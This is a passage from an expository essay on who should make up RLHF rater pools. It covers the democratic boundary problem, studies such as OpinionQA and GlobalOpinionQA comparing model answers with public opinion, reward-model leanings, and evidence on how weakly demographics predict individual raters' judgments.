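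Suppose 80 percent of people in country A and 30 percent in country B accept a certain output, and the developer trains the model to give it if a majority of raters approve. The developer has 70 percent of its users in A and 30 percent in B, so in a pool that matches its users, 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65 percent approve. If the pool instead draws equally from the two countries, 55 percent approve. But B has four times as many inhabitants as A, so a pool that matches their combined population is 20 percent A and 80 percent B. Only 40 percent of that pool approve, and the developer trains the model to avoid the output. The output gets a majority only when more than 40 percent of the pool comes from A.

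The user pool and the inhabitant pool are both demographically representative, and each could be a flawless sample of its population. Weighting doesn't help the company choose between them. With 1,000 raters split 70/30, it could weight the judgments to match the 20/80 population, which would reduce the effective sample to about 457. The company can use sampling theory to work out how to match any target and how much precision it will lose, but not to decide which target to match.

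### The boundary problem

Political philosophers call this difficulty the boundary problem. A vote is democratic only relative to some group of people, and the vote cannot show that the group was the right one. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives the example of a Stockholm referendum on charging drivers to enter the city. Only city residents could vote, although many people from the suburbs drove in regularly. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected the question of who makes up "the people".

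Voting on the boundary seems to raise the same problem again, because a company that asked raters which countries to recruit from would first need to decide whom to ask. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle such disputes. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that a decision can be democratic even if nobody chose its rules democratically. They imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, decrees that everyone shall have a fair and equal chance to take part in decisions. A later unanimous vote under that rule would still be democratic. By the same reasoning, a company could set the boundaries of its rater pool without first holding a vote on them, though it would still need a good reason for its choice.

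The most popular candidate for such a reason is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects. National borders match that group poorly. Arrhenius points to the Barsebäck nuclear power station, which Sweden built just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled the decision through their parliament, but Danes would have suffered most from a serious accident. *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) suggests that territory was only ever a proxy for how often and how deeply people interact, and that it has become a poor one as states and businesses affect more people far away. A chatbot that one company runs for users around the world is a clear example of this distant influence.

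The philosopher Robert Goodin argues that the all-affected principle, taken seriously, would give a say to virtually everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading but objects that the principle then draws no boundaries. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes limiting it to people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. If the same limit applied to a company, a patient whose relatives ask its model about assisted dying might have a claim to a place in the rater pool, but people whom the model might affect in unforeseeable ways would not.

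Arrhenius prefers to keep the principle broad and vary how much influence it gives people. He thinks people should have more say the more they have at stake, and that this say need not be a vote. He uses this to answer Robert Nozick's example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all four, but her interest in whom she marries is strong enough to give her a veto, so the men can claim at most a chance to plead their case.

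This version of the principle supports demographic matching only if everyone in the target population has about the same at stake. Suppose that A and B have equal populations but people in B have twice as much at stake, perhaps because B is about to vote on the law that the output discusses. If influence is proportional to stakes, B should have two thirds of the weight. Approval then falls from 55 percent to about 47, and the output fails. A pool that matched the combined population exactly would have given the wrong answer by this standard.

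A rival principle gives a say to those who are subject to a decision, as citizens are subject to laws. Arrhenius doubts that this group is narrow, since everyone is subject to South African law in the sense that they could be prosecuted if they went there and broke it. In the same sense, a chatbot's refusals and rules bind anyone who could open an account. In a narrower sense they bind only the people who use it, and on that reading the principle might favour users.

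*Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that the right decision-makers depend on the purpose of the practice and on the circumstances, and it rejects the search for a single principle. Applicants for a university post, for example, have more at stake than anyone else, yet nobody thinks they should vote on the appointment. If a vote is meant to find correct answers, Arrhenius allows that who gets to vote might depend on people's ability to get them right rather than on their stakes. The same could hold for raters who check a model's medical facts.

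Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that one can't settle who decides without also settling where the decision applies and which issues it covers. A company has some control over all three. It could offer separate versions of its model in A and B, and let each country's raters decide for their own version. The disputed output would then appear in A, where 80 percent accept it, and not in B, where 70 percent reject it. That works less well if people in B can use A's version, or if people in A ask about B's laws.

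## Do language models' opinions match the public's?

A developer who has chosen a target population can ask how closely a model's answers resemble that population's. A mismatch might reveal whom the rater pool left out. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure the resemblance in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using a set of survey questions they called OpinionQA. They do not think models hold opinions of their own, and use "opinions" as shorthand for the views of the people who shaped the models. The nine models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use their questions and their measure.

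### How OpinionQA compares a model with the public

The 1,498 questions come from 15 polls run between 2017 and 2021 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They cover subjects from gun ownership to trust in science. Because Pew recorded its respondents' backgrounds, Santurkar and colleagues could work out how the US public as a whole answered each question, and how each of 60 overlapping groups did, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

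The researchers gave a model each question in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave each answer's letter as the next piece of text. They set aside the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100 percent. The result is a percentage for each answer, as in a poll.

They then measured how far the model's percentages were from people's, using the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of the order of the answers. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". Their score for opinion alignment is:

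alignment = the average, over all questions, of 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers. W is the smallest average number of steps that people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the people and the model are at opposite ends of the scale on every question.

Suppose a survey asks whether assisted dying should be legal, and 40 percent of respondents strongly agree, 30 percent agree, 20 percent disagree and 10 percent strongly disagree. If a model always chooses "strongly disagree", these groups' answers are three, two, one and zero steps from the model's. The average distance is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2 steps, out of a possible 3, so the model scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

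A model that always chooses the most popular answer, "strongly agree", scores only 0.67, because 60 percent of people chose something else. It would score 0.73 by always choosing "agree", which is less popular but closer to the middle. To score 1, a model would have to strongly support legalisation 40 percent of the time and strongly oppose it 10 percent of the time. A chatbot that lays out both sides and takes no position could only choose the refusal option on this question, and the score leaves out refusals.

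### What the nine models' answers showed

All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

The table gives three OpenAI models' scores for some of the groups. One of them, davinci, is a base model, which OpenAI trained only to continue internet text. OpenAI used human feedback in training the other two.

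| Group | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
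| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.698 |

Among these groups, davinci was closest to poorer and less educated people and, by ideology, to moderates. The feedback-trained models were closer to liberals, graduates and richer people. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards those groups, but the shift was only relative, because text-davinci-003 matched liberals less well than davinci did and matched the very conservative much less well. The feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs behaved much like a base model, so feedback training does not always have this effect.

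The gap between liberals and the very conservative in text-davinci-003 was 0.06. On a question with four answers, that is equivalent to 18 percent of people moving one step along the scale. The lean also varied by subject, and on religion the model was closest to conservatives.

Text-davinci-003 scored low partly because, on most questions, it put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. A model that does this cannot score well with any group whose members disagree. When Santurkar and colleagues instead compared it with each group's most popular answers on contentious topics, its answers were close to those of liberals and moderates. It expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, which is more uniform than any real group of liberals.

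The researchers also told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved a little closer to those of the group they were given. But the improvement was about the same for every group, so the gaps in how well the models matched different groups remained.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the raters in the InstructGPT survey, who were mostly young graduates. They also linked the models' poor match with people aged 65 or over to that survey, which included no one that old. However, they warn that their method does not recover the rater pool's views, because OpenAI has not published who rated the models it sells. Their own figures also give reason to doubt the link. If a shortage of older raters had caused the gap between the youngest and oldest groups, feedback training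 should have widened it, but the gap was 0.025 in davinci, which no rater had influenced, and only 0.002 in the feedback-trained text-davinci-003.

The OpinionQA paper also warns developers about how they use its scores, offering the dataset as a way to notice problems and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched the public perfectly would reproduce its prejudices, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

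### Comparisons between countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built an international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,556 questions in two international surveys, and gave it to one of Anthropic's models. They compared the percentage the model gave each answer with the percentage of respondents in each country who chose it, using a measure that ignores the order of the answers. The model's answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

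The model's answers were also far more uniform than those of any country's population. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose that answer. Asking how a Russian would answer brought the model closer to Russians' views on average, though it sometimes relied on stereotypes; asking in Russian did not bring it closer. For example, when answering as a Russian, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent of actual Russians.

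Some researchers now use these surveys as the kind of target that Santurkar and colleagues warned against. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) proposes a method that predicts a country's spread of opinion by constructing plausible demographic groups from public statistics, and tests it on GlobalOpinionQA. Matching survey results is a reasonable goal for a developer who wants to forecast surveys, but using those results as the standard for what a model should tell its users is contested.

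### Whether the answers mean anything

All of these findings assume that the letter a model chooses depends at least partly on the content of the question. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested this by giving 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers cancelled this out by averaging results over many different answer orders, the base models' answers were almost evenly split, whatever the question. GPT-4 did better, but its answers were closer to the census data than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

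A model that splits its answers evenly among the options, whatever the question, will still appear to represent some groups better than others. In the assisted dying example, it scores 0.83 against the public, who divide 40/30/20/10, but it would score 0.65 against a more united group that divided 70/20/5/5.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA. The groups that the base models had seemed to represent best were people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and these groups had the most evenly spread answers in their respective categories. People aged 65 or over and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers. So the finding that models represent older people badly may result more from how much older people agree with one another than from the models.

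This explanation fits the feedback-trained models less well. An even split of answers would put a model closest to moderates, but text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that a preference for certain answer letters or positions could have produced the liberal shift. But Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their tests with each question's answers in random order, and the pattern across groups stayed largely the same. After shuffling, text-davinci-003 still scored higher with atheists (0.705) than with Protestants (0.675).

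Later models are also sensitive to format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A ranking of the countries a model most resembles could therefore depend on how the researcher formatted the questions.

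Leaving out an answer option can matter just as much. Khan and colleagues re-examined an experiment that made a model choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The experiment's main findings did not hold up once the model could answer that it was indifferent.

People seldom give chatbots multiple-choice surveys. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions that places people on a left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. The quiz has no neutral answer. When not told to choose, all ten models tested often failed to pick an option, and several almost never picked one. In 95 percent of a sample of these failures, the model replied that it could not have an opinion.

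Röttger and colleagues then asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write something that took a clear side, such as a blog post. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in free text. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes were towards the right. Even within the multiple-choice version, replacing "your opinion" with a near-synonym could shift a model's position on the chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's.

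In defence of these tests, the direction of the lean is steadier than its size. Both models stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the quiz by citing earlier research in which models leaned the same way on a range of political tests. But these tests share a format, so their agreement does not show how a model will respond to someone who asks for help with an essay on taxation. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations that cause concern and limiting conclusions to those situations.

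### Newer models and other measures

Some later studies asked about topics other than politics. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, gave 11 models 400 everyday rules of conduct and asked what share of people would agree with each. They compared the models' answers with those of 100 American crowdworkers. Nine of the models were closest to workers aged 18 to 29, and eight were closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000. However, each group was small, and the researchers reduced its views to its most common answer. The models' scores also depended on the prompt. On one set of rules, adding descriptions of the answer options raised the average error of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 0.77 steps to 2.56, out of a possible 4.

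*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the conflicting results by separating two tasks. A model can answer many times, each time as if it were one member of the public, or it can predict the percentages directly. The study used 59 of Pew's economic questions and three pairs of recent open models, each pair made up of a base model and a version with further training. In the first task the models replied in free text, which avoids the bias towards certain answer letters, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories.

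The base models came closer to the public when answering as individuals. The further-trained models gave much more repetitive answers and made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really are, but they were generally better at predicting the percentages. The best predictor was Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from 2026, with less than half the error of guessing an even split. The researchers could not compare it with its base model, which Anthropic has not released. A model can predict public opinion fairly accurately without reflecting it in its own answers.

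*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error, with the weakest effect for race. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that models exaggerate differences between groups, and suggests that the effect of demographic prompts depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Neither finding supports using a model in place of human raters from a group.

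A model could match the public's answers to each question and still miss how opinions on different questions are linked. For example, the groups most in favour of assisted dying may also be the ones most in favour of legal abortion. A model might get the overall support for each policy right but attach it to different groups. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for such patterns across 193 World Values Survey questions, using a small model called phi-3. A version that other researchers had trained on posts by members of particular groups matched the answers to single questions better than the original phi-3 did when given a description of the group. The prompted version was slightly better at reproducing the links between questions, but neither came close to the human pattern.

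### The opinions of reward models

Reward models reflect raters' choices more directly than chatbots do, because a chatbot's answers reflect every stage of its training. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven openly available reward models score each possible answer to 493 OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into percentages with a multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the 60 demographic groups, from closest match to most distant, was similar across models. The models were closest to Southerners with little formal education, almost the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues had found for OpenAI's feedback-trained chatbots.

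The reward models may have inherited their closeness to less educated, poorer and Southern respondents from their base models, since these groups were also the closest to davinci in their respective categories. If the reward models gave different answers similar scores, their percentages would also have been nearly even, which by itself favours groups with evenly spread opinions. The closeness is therefore not enough to conclude that people from these groups trained the reward models.

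In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used chatbot ratings instead of survey questions. The ratings came from PRISM, the Oxford dataset in which about 1,500 people from around the world rated answers to their own prompts. For each of nine reward models, they counted how often the model and a participant rated the same one of two answers higher. Depending on the model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of agreement was 8 to 16 percentage points by religion, 3 to 8 by location and 1 to 6 by gender.

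The gaps by religion are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Comparing extremes tends to give larger gaps when there are many groups and some are small, and one model's 10-point gap was within the range of chance. The gaps by location were smaller but statistically firmer, exceeding the range of chance for eight of the nine models. Li and colleagues suggest that companies recruit raters unevenly across the world, but did not test this. They found that two reward models with the same base model but different preference data had different gaps, 15 points against 10 by religion and 8 against 5 by location. The data therefore seem to matter, but preference datasets differ in their prompts, answers and instructions as well as in their raters.

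### Other explanations for a skew

The rater pool is only one possible cause of any lean in a model's answers towards some groups. Another is the text on which developers first train the model. Durmus and colleagues say the model they tested was first trained mostly on English text, and think this text and the English-language ratings probably explain its Western tilt. They describe the raters, who were mainly North Americans, as roughly matching the US census, though Anthropic's red team had far more graduates than the public. Durmus and colleagues also checked whether more RLHF changed whose opinions the model resembled, and "surprisingly found no strong effects". If the raters had been the main source of the tilt, more training on their judgments should have strengthened it.

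The company's instructions are another possible cause of the lean. According to Santurkar and colleagues, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by training it on sample answers that people had written, without a reward model. Its answers were already closer to the views of liberals than to those of very conservative people, so comparisons between outputs cannot have produced the whole lean. The people who write sample answers follow a company's guidelines, and a rule against offensive answers could move a model's answers on race or gender in the same direction no matter who applied it. But written principles may have less effect than intended. Some of Anthropic's encouraged its model to consider perspectives from outside the United States, and the Western tilt remained.

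Training for truthfulness may also contribute. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first tested three ordinary reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. One of them, UltraRM, is also among the seven that Elle found closest to less educated Southerners, so two tests of the same reward model can give quite different results.

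Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using material such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the small amount of political content they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the new reward models also preferred the left-leaning statements. This preference was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxation the models preferred right-leaning statements.

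The experiment does not establish that the left is right more often. Many of the statements express values that no fact can settle, and GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, so they may differ in ways other than their politics. The style of the true and false sentences seemed to explain the result for one of the four datasets, but Fulay and colleagues could not explain the rest. Still, raters' political preferences played no part in training these models, so a model's left lean does not by itself show that left-leaning raters trained it.

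Surveys of finished models cannot separate these causes, because developers who change the raters usually change the training text, the instructions and the tasks as well. To isolate the raters' effect, a researcher has to change only the rater pool.

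## How well do demographics predict what raters judge?

Changing the demographics of a rater pool can change a model only if people in different groups tend to judge its outputs differently. Researchers who recorded raters' backgrounds have found that ratings differ between groups, but differ much more between individuals within each group.

### Group differences in four datasets

Researchers designed four datasets largely to make such comparisons possible. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oxford collection of chatbot ratings from around the world. Two more datasets come mainly from Google. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced DICES, on the safety of chatbot conversations, and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, on the safety of AI-generated images. The largest dataset is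 HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) present in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants.

| Dataset | Raters | Task |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Talk to some of 21 models and score their replies |
| DICES (main part) | 104 people in the United States | Judge whether each of 350 conversations was safe |
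| DIVE | 637 people in 30 groups by age, gender and ethnicity | Score the harmfulness of about 50 images each, from a set of 1,000 |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 people in the United States and Britain | Talk to two of 28 models at once and pick the better one |

In one DICES conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully encouraged it. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. With so few raters, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration.

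Demographics predicted much less across the whole of DICES, which has 1,340 conversations and raters in India as well as the United States. With other traits held constant, neither ethnicity nor gender alone made a clear difference to how often people called a conversation unsafe, but some combinations did. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, though this estimate rests on few people, since the pool had only 24 men and women in that ethnic category. Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about whether older raters were stricter or more lenient. The gap between the raters and Google's own safety experts was wider. On 34 percent of the 350 conversations in the main part, the expert label differed from the raters' majority, usually because the expert considered the conversation unsafe.

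The differences in DIVE are easier to trust because the groups are larger and of nearly equal size. Black raters gave a higher harm score than White raters with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. When the researchers asked how harmful other people would find the image, the probabilities fell to 0.53 for ethnicity and 0.52 for gender. Ordinary images might divide the groups less, because Rastogi and colleagues chose images that people trained in safety policy had already disagreed about.

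Raters who shared several traits sometimes agreed with one another more than raters who shared only one. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a score of 1 means members agree with one another as much as they do with outsiders. Women scored 1.04 and Black raters 1.12, but Black raters aged 18 to 27 scored 1.39.

In HUMAINE, model rankings varied more by age than by political affiliation or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. But many of the 28 models had nearly equal scores, so a slight change in preference could move a model several places. The differences may also have little to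 do with values. Participants called a tie 65 percent of the time when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 percent when asked for an overall winner.

PRISM has a wider range of countries but fewer people from each. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. Some of these regional shifts may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could do badly in a region because people there asked about things it handled poorly. Background influenced those choices. The researchers tested many links between a trait and a topic, and 11 percent were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1 percent.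 For instance, older people talked more about elections, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

### Average gaps and individual raters

A difference between two groups' averages can be certain and still be almost useless for predicting what any one member thinks. Suppose 60 percent of graduates and 50 percent of non-graduates approve of an answer on assisted dying. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would estimate the gap at 10 points, give or take about 4, leaving little doubt that it exists.

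In a pool with equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, where 60 percent of graduates and 50 percent of non-graduates vote "approve", guessing "approve" for every rater is right 55 percent of the time. Someone who knows each rater's education can't do better. Two raters with the same education agree 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for two raters with different education. Education accounts for 1 percent of the variation in votes.

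Real ratings follow a similar pattern. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined DICES and two other sets of offensive-language ratings. No single demographic trait accounted for more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people judged the same text, or more than 1.7 percent in DICES. Pairs of raters agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

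These percentages can make group differences look smaller than they are. If two equally large groups have a combined approval rate of 50 percent, a group difference that explains 6.2 percent of the variation is a gap of about 25 percentage points, and one that explains 1.7 percent is a gap of about 13. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar contrast in ratings of whether tweets were sexist. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variation, leaving at most 8 percent for the raters' demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater. Men and women did not differ significantly.

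The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a fact about its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict individual raters' judgments, using data from 5,002 Americans who had marked online comments as toxic or not. Their first model learned each rater's habits separately. The second added a component shared by all raters in a demographic group, such as women. The third was the same as the second, except that the researchers assigned raters to groups at random. If demographics carried useful information, the second model should have predicted better than the third. For women, the three models scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100, and no difference was statistically significant for any gender, age, education or sexual orientation group.

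All three models already had ratings by the same people, which made it harder for demographics to improve the predictions. A company recruiting new raters has no such record, so a person's group might give it a useful first guess. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested this case in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a language model on the judgments of 2,614 raters across five tasks, including DICES. For raters in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat, but adding an ID number for each rater improved them much more. Adding the demographics to the ID number brought no further gain. For raters outside the training data, the demographics were almost useless. Most of the improvement from demographics in the first group had come from people with a unique combination of traits, which identified them much as an ID number would.

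*Beyond Demographics* suggests that people have stable habits of judgment that their demographics do not capture, so a developer who replaces one 60-year-old graduate with another may change the ratings considerably. But a model can miss a real demographic pattern, especially where it has few raters to learn from.

Whole pools with the same demographic make-up can also differ. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, randomly split more than 4,000 raters of online comments into two halves with similar backgrounds. Only about half of the patterns they found, such as links between a rater's country and reactions to certain words, appeared in both halves. In two other datasets, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself once the researchers accounted for some raters being stricter than others overall. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects, perhaps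 because it didn't account for strictness. The remaining effects were mostly effects of the text, but a few depended on both the text and the rater. For instance, hateful words raised older people's offensiveness scores more than younger people's.

Demographic groups may hardly differ in how they judge everyday dilemmas. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues asked 550 people what someone should do in situations such as seeing a cheap trip to Iceland on sale for only five more minutes. Each of the 2,262 dilemmas had one option that displayed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness and one that did not. People chose the option that displayed the trait at similar rates across the recorded age, gender and nationality groups. Americans and English people both chose the empathetic option 42 percent of the time. One of the larger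 gaps was between people aged 18 to 34, at 47 percent, and those aged 45 to 54, at 41 percent.

These averages cover hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences could cancel out. If young people favoured empathy towards colleagues and older people favoured it towards relatives, both groups could still have the same overall rate. Each dilemma had ten raters, too few for the researchers to compare groups on it. Most raters also lived in the United States or Britain, and the dilemmas avoided the moral disputes on which groups might be expected to disagree.

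Some developers hope to make up for a shortage of raters by asking a language model to answer as a person with a certain background. Describing that person in more detail does not reliably make the answers more accurate. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the recorded traits on five small open models and compared the models' ratings with those of the people described. Agreement was usually highest with one to three traits, if traits helped at all, and fell when the prompt listed all of them. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no demographic information. The comparison somewhat favours short lists, because a dataset with eight traits has 56 combinations of three from which to pick the best, but only one combination of eight. The experiment also tests how accurately the models represent groups, so low agreement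 may result from the models' errors and not from people in a group having little in common.

### How small gaps change a pool's verdict

When a developer averages many ratings, individual quirks tend to cancel out, but a difference between groups does not. Wang and colleagues express this by dividing the error in predicting an average judgment into two parts:

expected squared error = error in the predicted average + σ² / n

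Here σ² is the variance of the individual quirks and n is the number of raters. With one rater, the second part can hide any improvement in the first, but the second part is a hundredth of that size with 100 raters.

In their experiments, giving language models the raters' backgrounds and having them reason about the effects barely changed accuracy on individual raters (0.587 to 0.588), but it cut the squared error in predicting the whole pool's average judgment from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of this gain may come simply from varying the predictions. A model given no information about the raters has no basis for predicting different answers for different people, so it describes a divided pool badly.

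When a pool consists of two groups, changing its make-up changes its approval rate by the gap between the groups multiplied by the change in one group's share. Suppose that 53 percent of graduates and 43 percent of non-graduates approve of an answer. Approval would be 52 percent in a pool that is 90 percent graduates, like OpenAI's early ones. In a pool that is one third graduates, like the American public, it would fall to about 46 percent, and the majority would reject the answer.

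RLHF can magnify this difference. In the idealised setting of the earlier two-to-one example, with a penalty strength of 0.1, a model trained on the first pool would give the answer 69 percent of the time, and a model trained on the second about 19 percent. But small gaps matter most when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 80 percent of graduates and 70 percent of non-graduates approved, a majority would approve in any mixture of the two groups.

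Kirk and colleagues simulated a simpler decision with PRISM's representative US sample. They drew 100 people, found the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how everyone else had rated it. A model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than one chosen by 100 people from the full sample. A model chosen by 100 White people seemed to suit the population slightly better than a representative sample's choice, but it suited non-White people worse. Smaller random samples were more likely to pick an unpopular model. No model was the favourite of a majority, even when people chose from only four.

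Groups may also disagree on only a small share of outputs. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters judging the 450 DIVE images that might express bias. They found 24 to 28 images that a panel of Black, Latino or South Asian raters would usually flag as unsafe and a panel of the other raters would usually pass. These disagreements would barely affect an average over all 450 images, but they may involve the images that matter most to the people depicted.

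Matching the population would not necessarily change the verdict on such cases. In the lynching conversation, 61 of the 104 DICES raters chose "unsafe". But Aroyo and colleagues had aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters. If 13 percent of the raters were Black, roughly the Black share of the US population, and everyone else judged as the White raters did, only about 40 percent of the pool would call the conversation unsafe.

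### Sampling by viewpoint

Since demographics are only a rough guide to people's judgments, a developer could instead recruit raters by their values. A pool for questions about assisted dying might match the public on religious observance, or on how people rank personal freedom against protecting the vulnerable. Rastogi and colleagues suggest testing whether profiles of raters' values predict their safety ratings.

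Some evidence suggests that raters' moral and political views predict their judgments better than demographics do. Maurer and colleagues split a rater pool in two, and in both halves the only rater characteristic with a clear effect by itself was the moral importance people attach to protecting others from harm. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that political ideology had the strongest link with people's choices when they labelled social media posts about US elections. The link was modest, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it concerned whether a post was speculation. In HUMAINE, however, political affiliation mattered less than age.

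People may also say they value one thing and reward another. Before PRISM's participants talked to any models, they rated how important it was that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring one model's reply to another's. Kirk and colleagues think the design of the task or the particular conversations may partly explain this. But if the weak relationship holds more generally, a pool that matched the public's stated values could still produce unrepresentative ratings.

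More specific questions predict better, but they can be nearly the same as the judgment being predicted. In another dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, one of the best predictors of how toxic people found a comment was whether they thought the website should remove it. Likewise, the best predictor of how someone rates an answer on assisted dying may be their opinion of assisted dying. To match raters to the public on that opinion, a developer would first have to survey the public about it, and would then already know much of what the raters could tell it.

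A developer who matches raters to the public on broader values has to decide which values to include and how to divide them up. A census records age and sex, but there is no comparable official list of moral outlooks. Choosing demographic traits also involves judgment, but choosing values comes closer to the dispute that the raters are supposed to settle. One developer might match a pool to the public on religious observance, and another on concern for personal freedom. Both could say they had sampled the public's values, yet their pools could reach opposite verdicts on assisted dying.

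## Does a more representative pool produce a different model?

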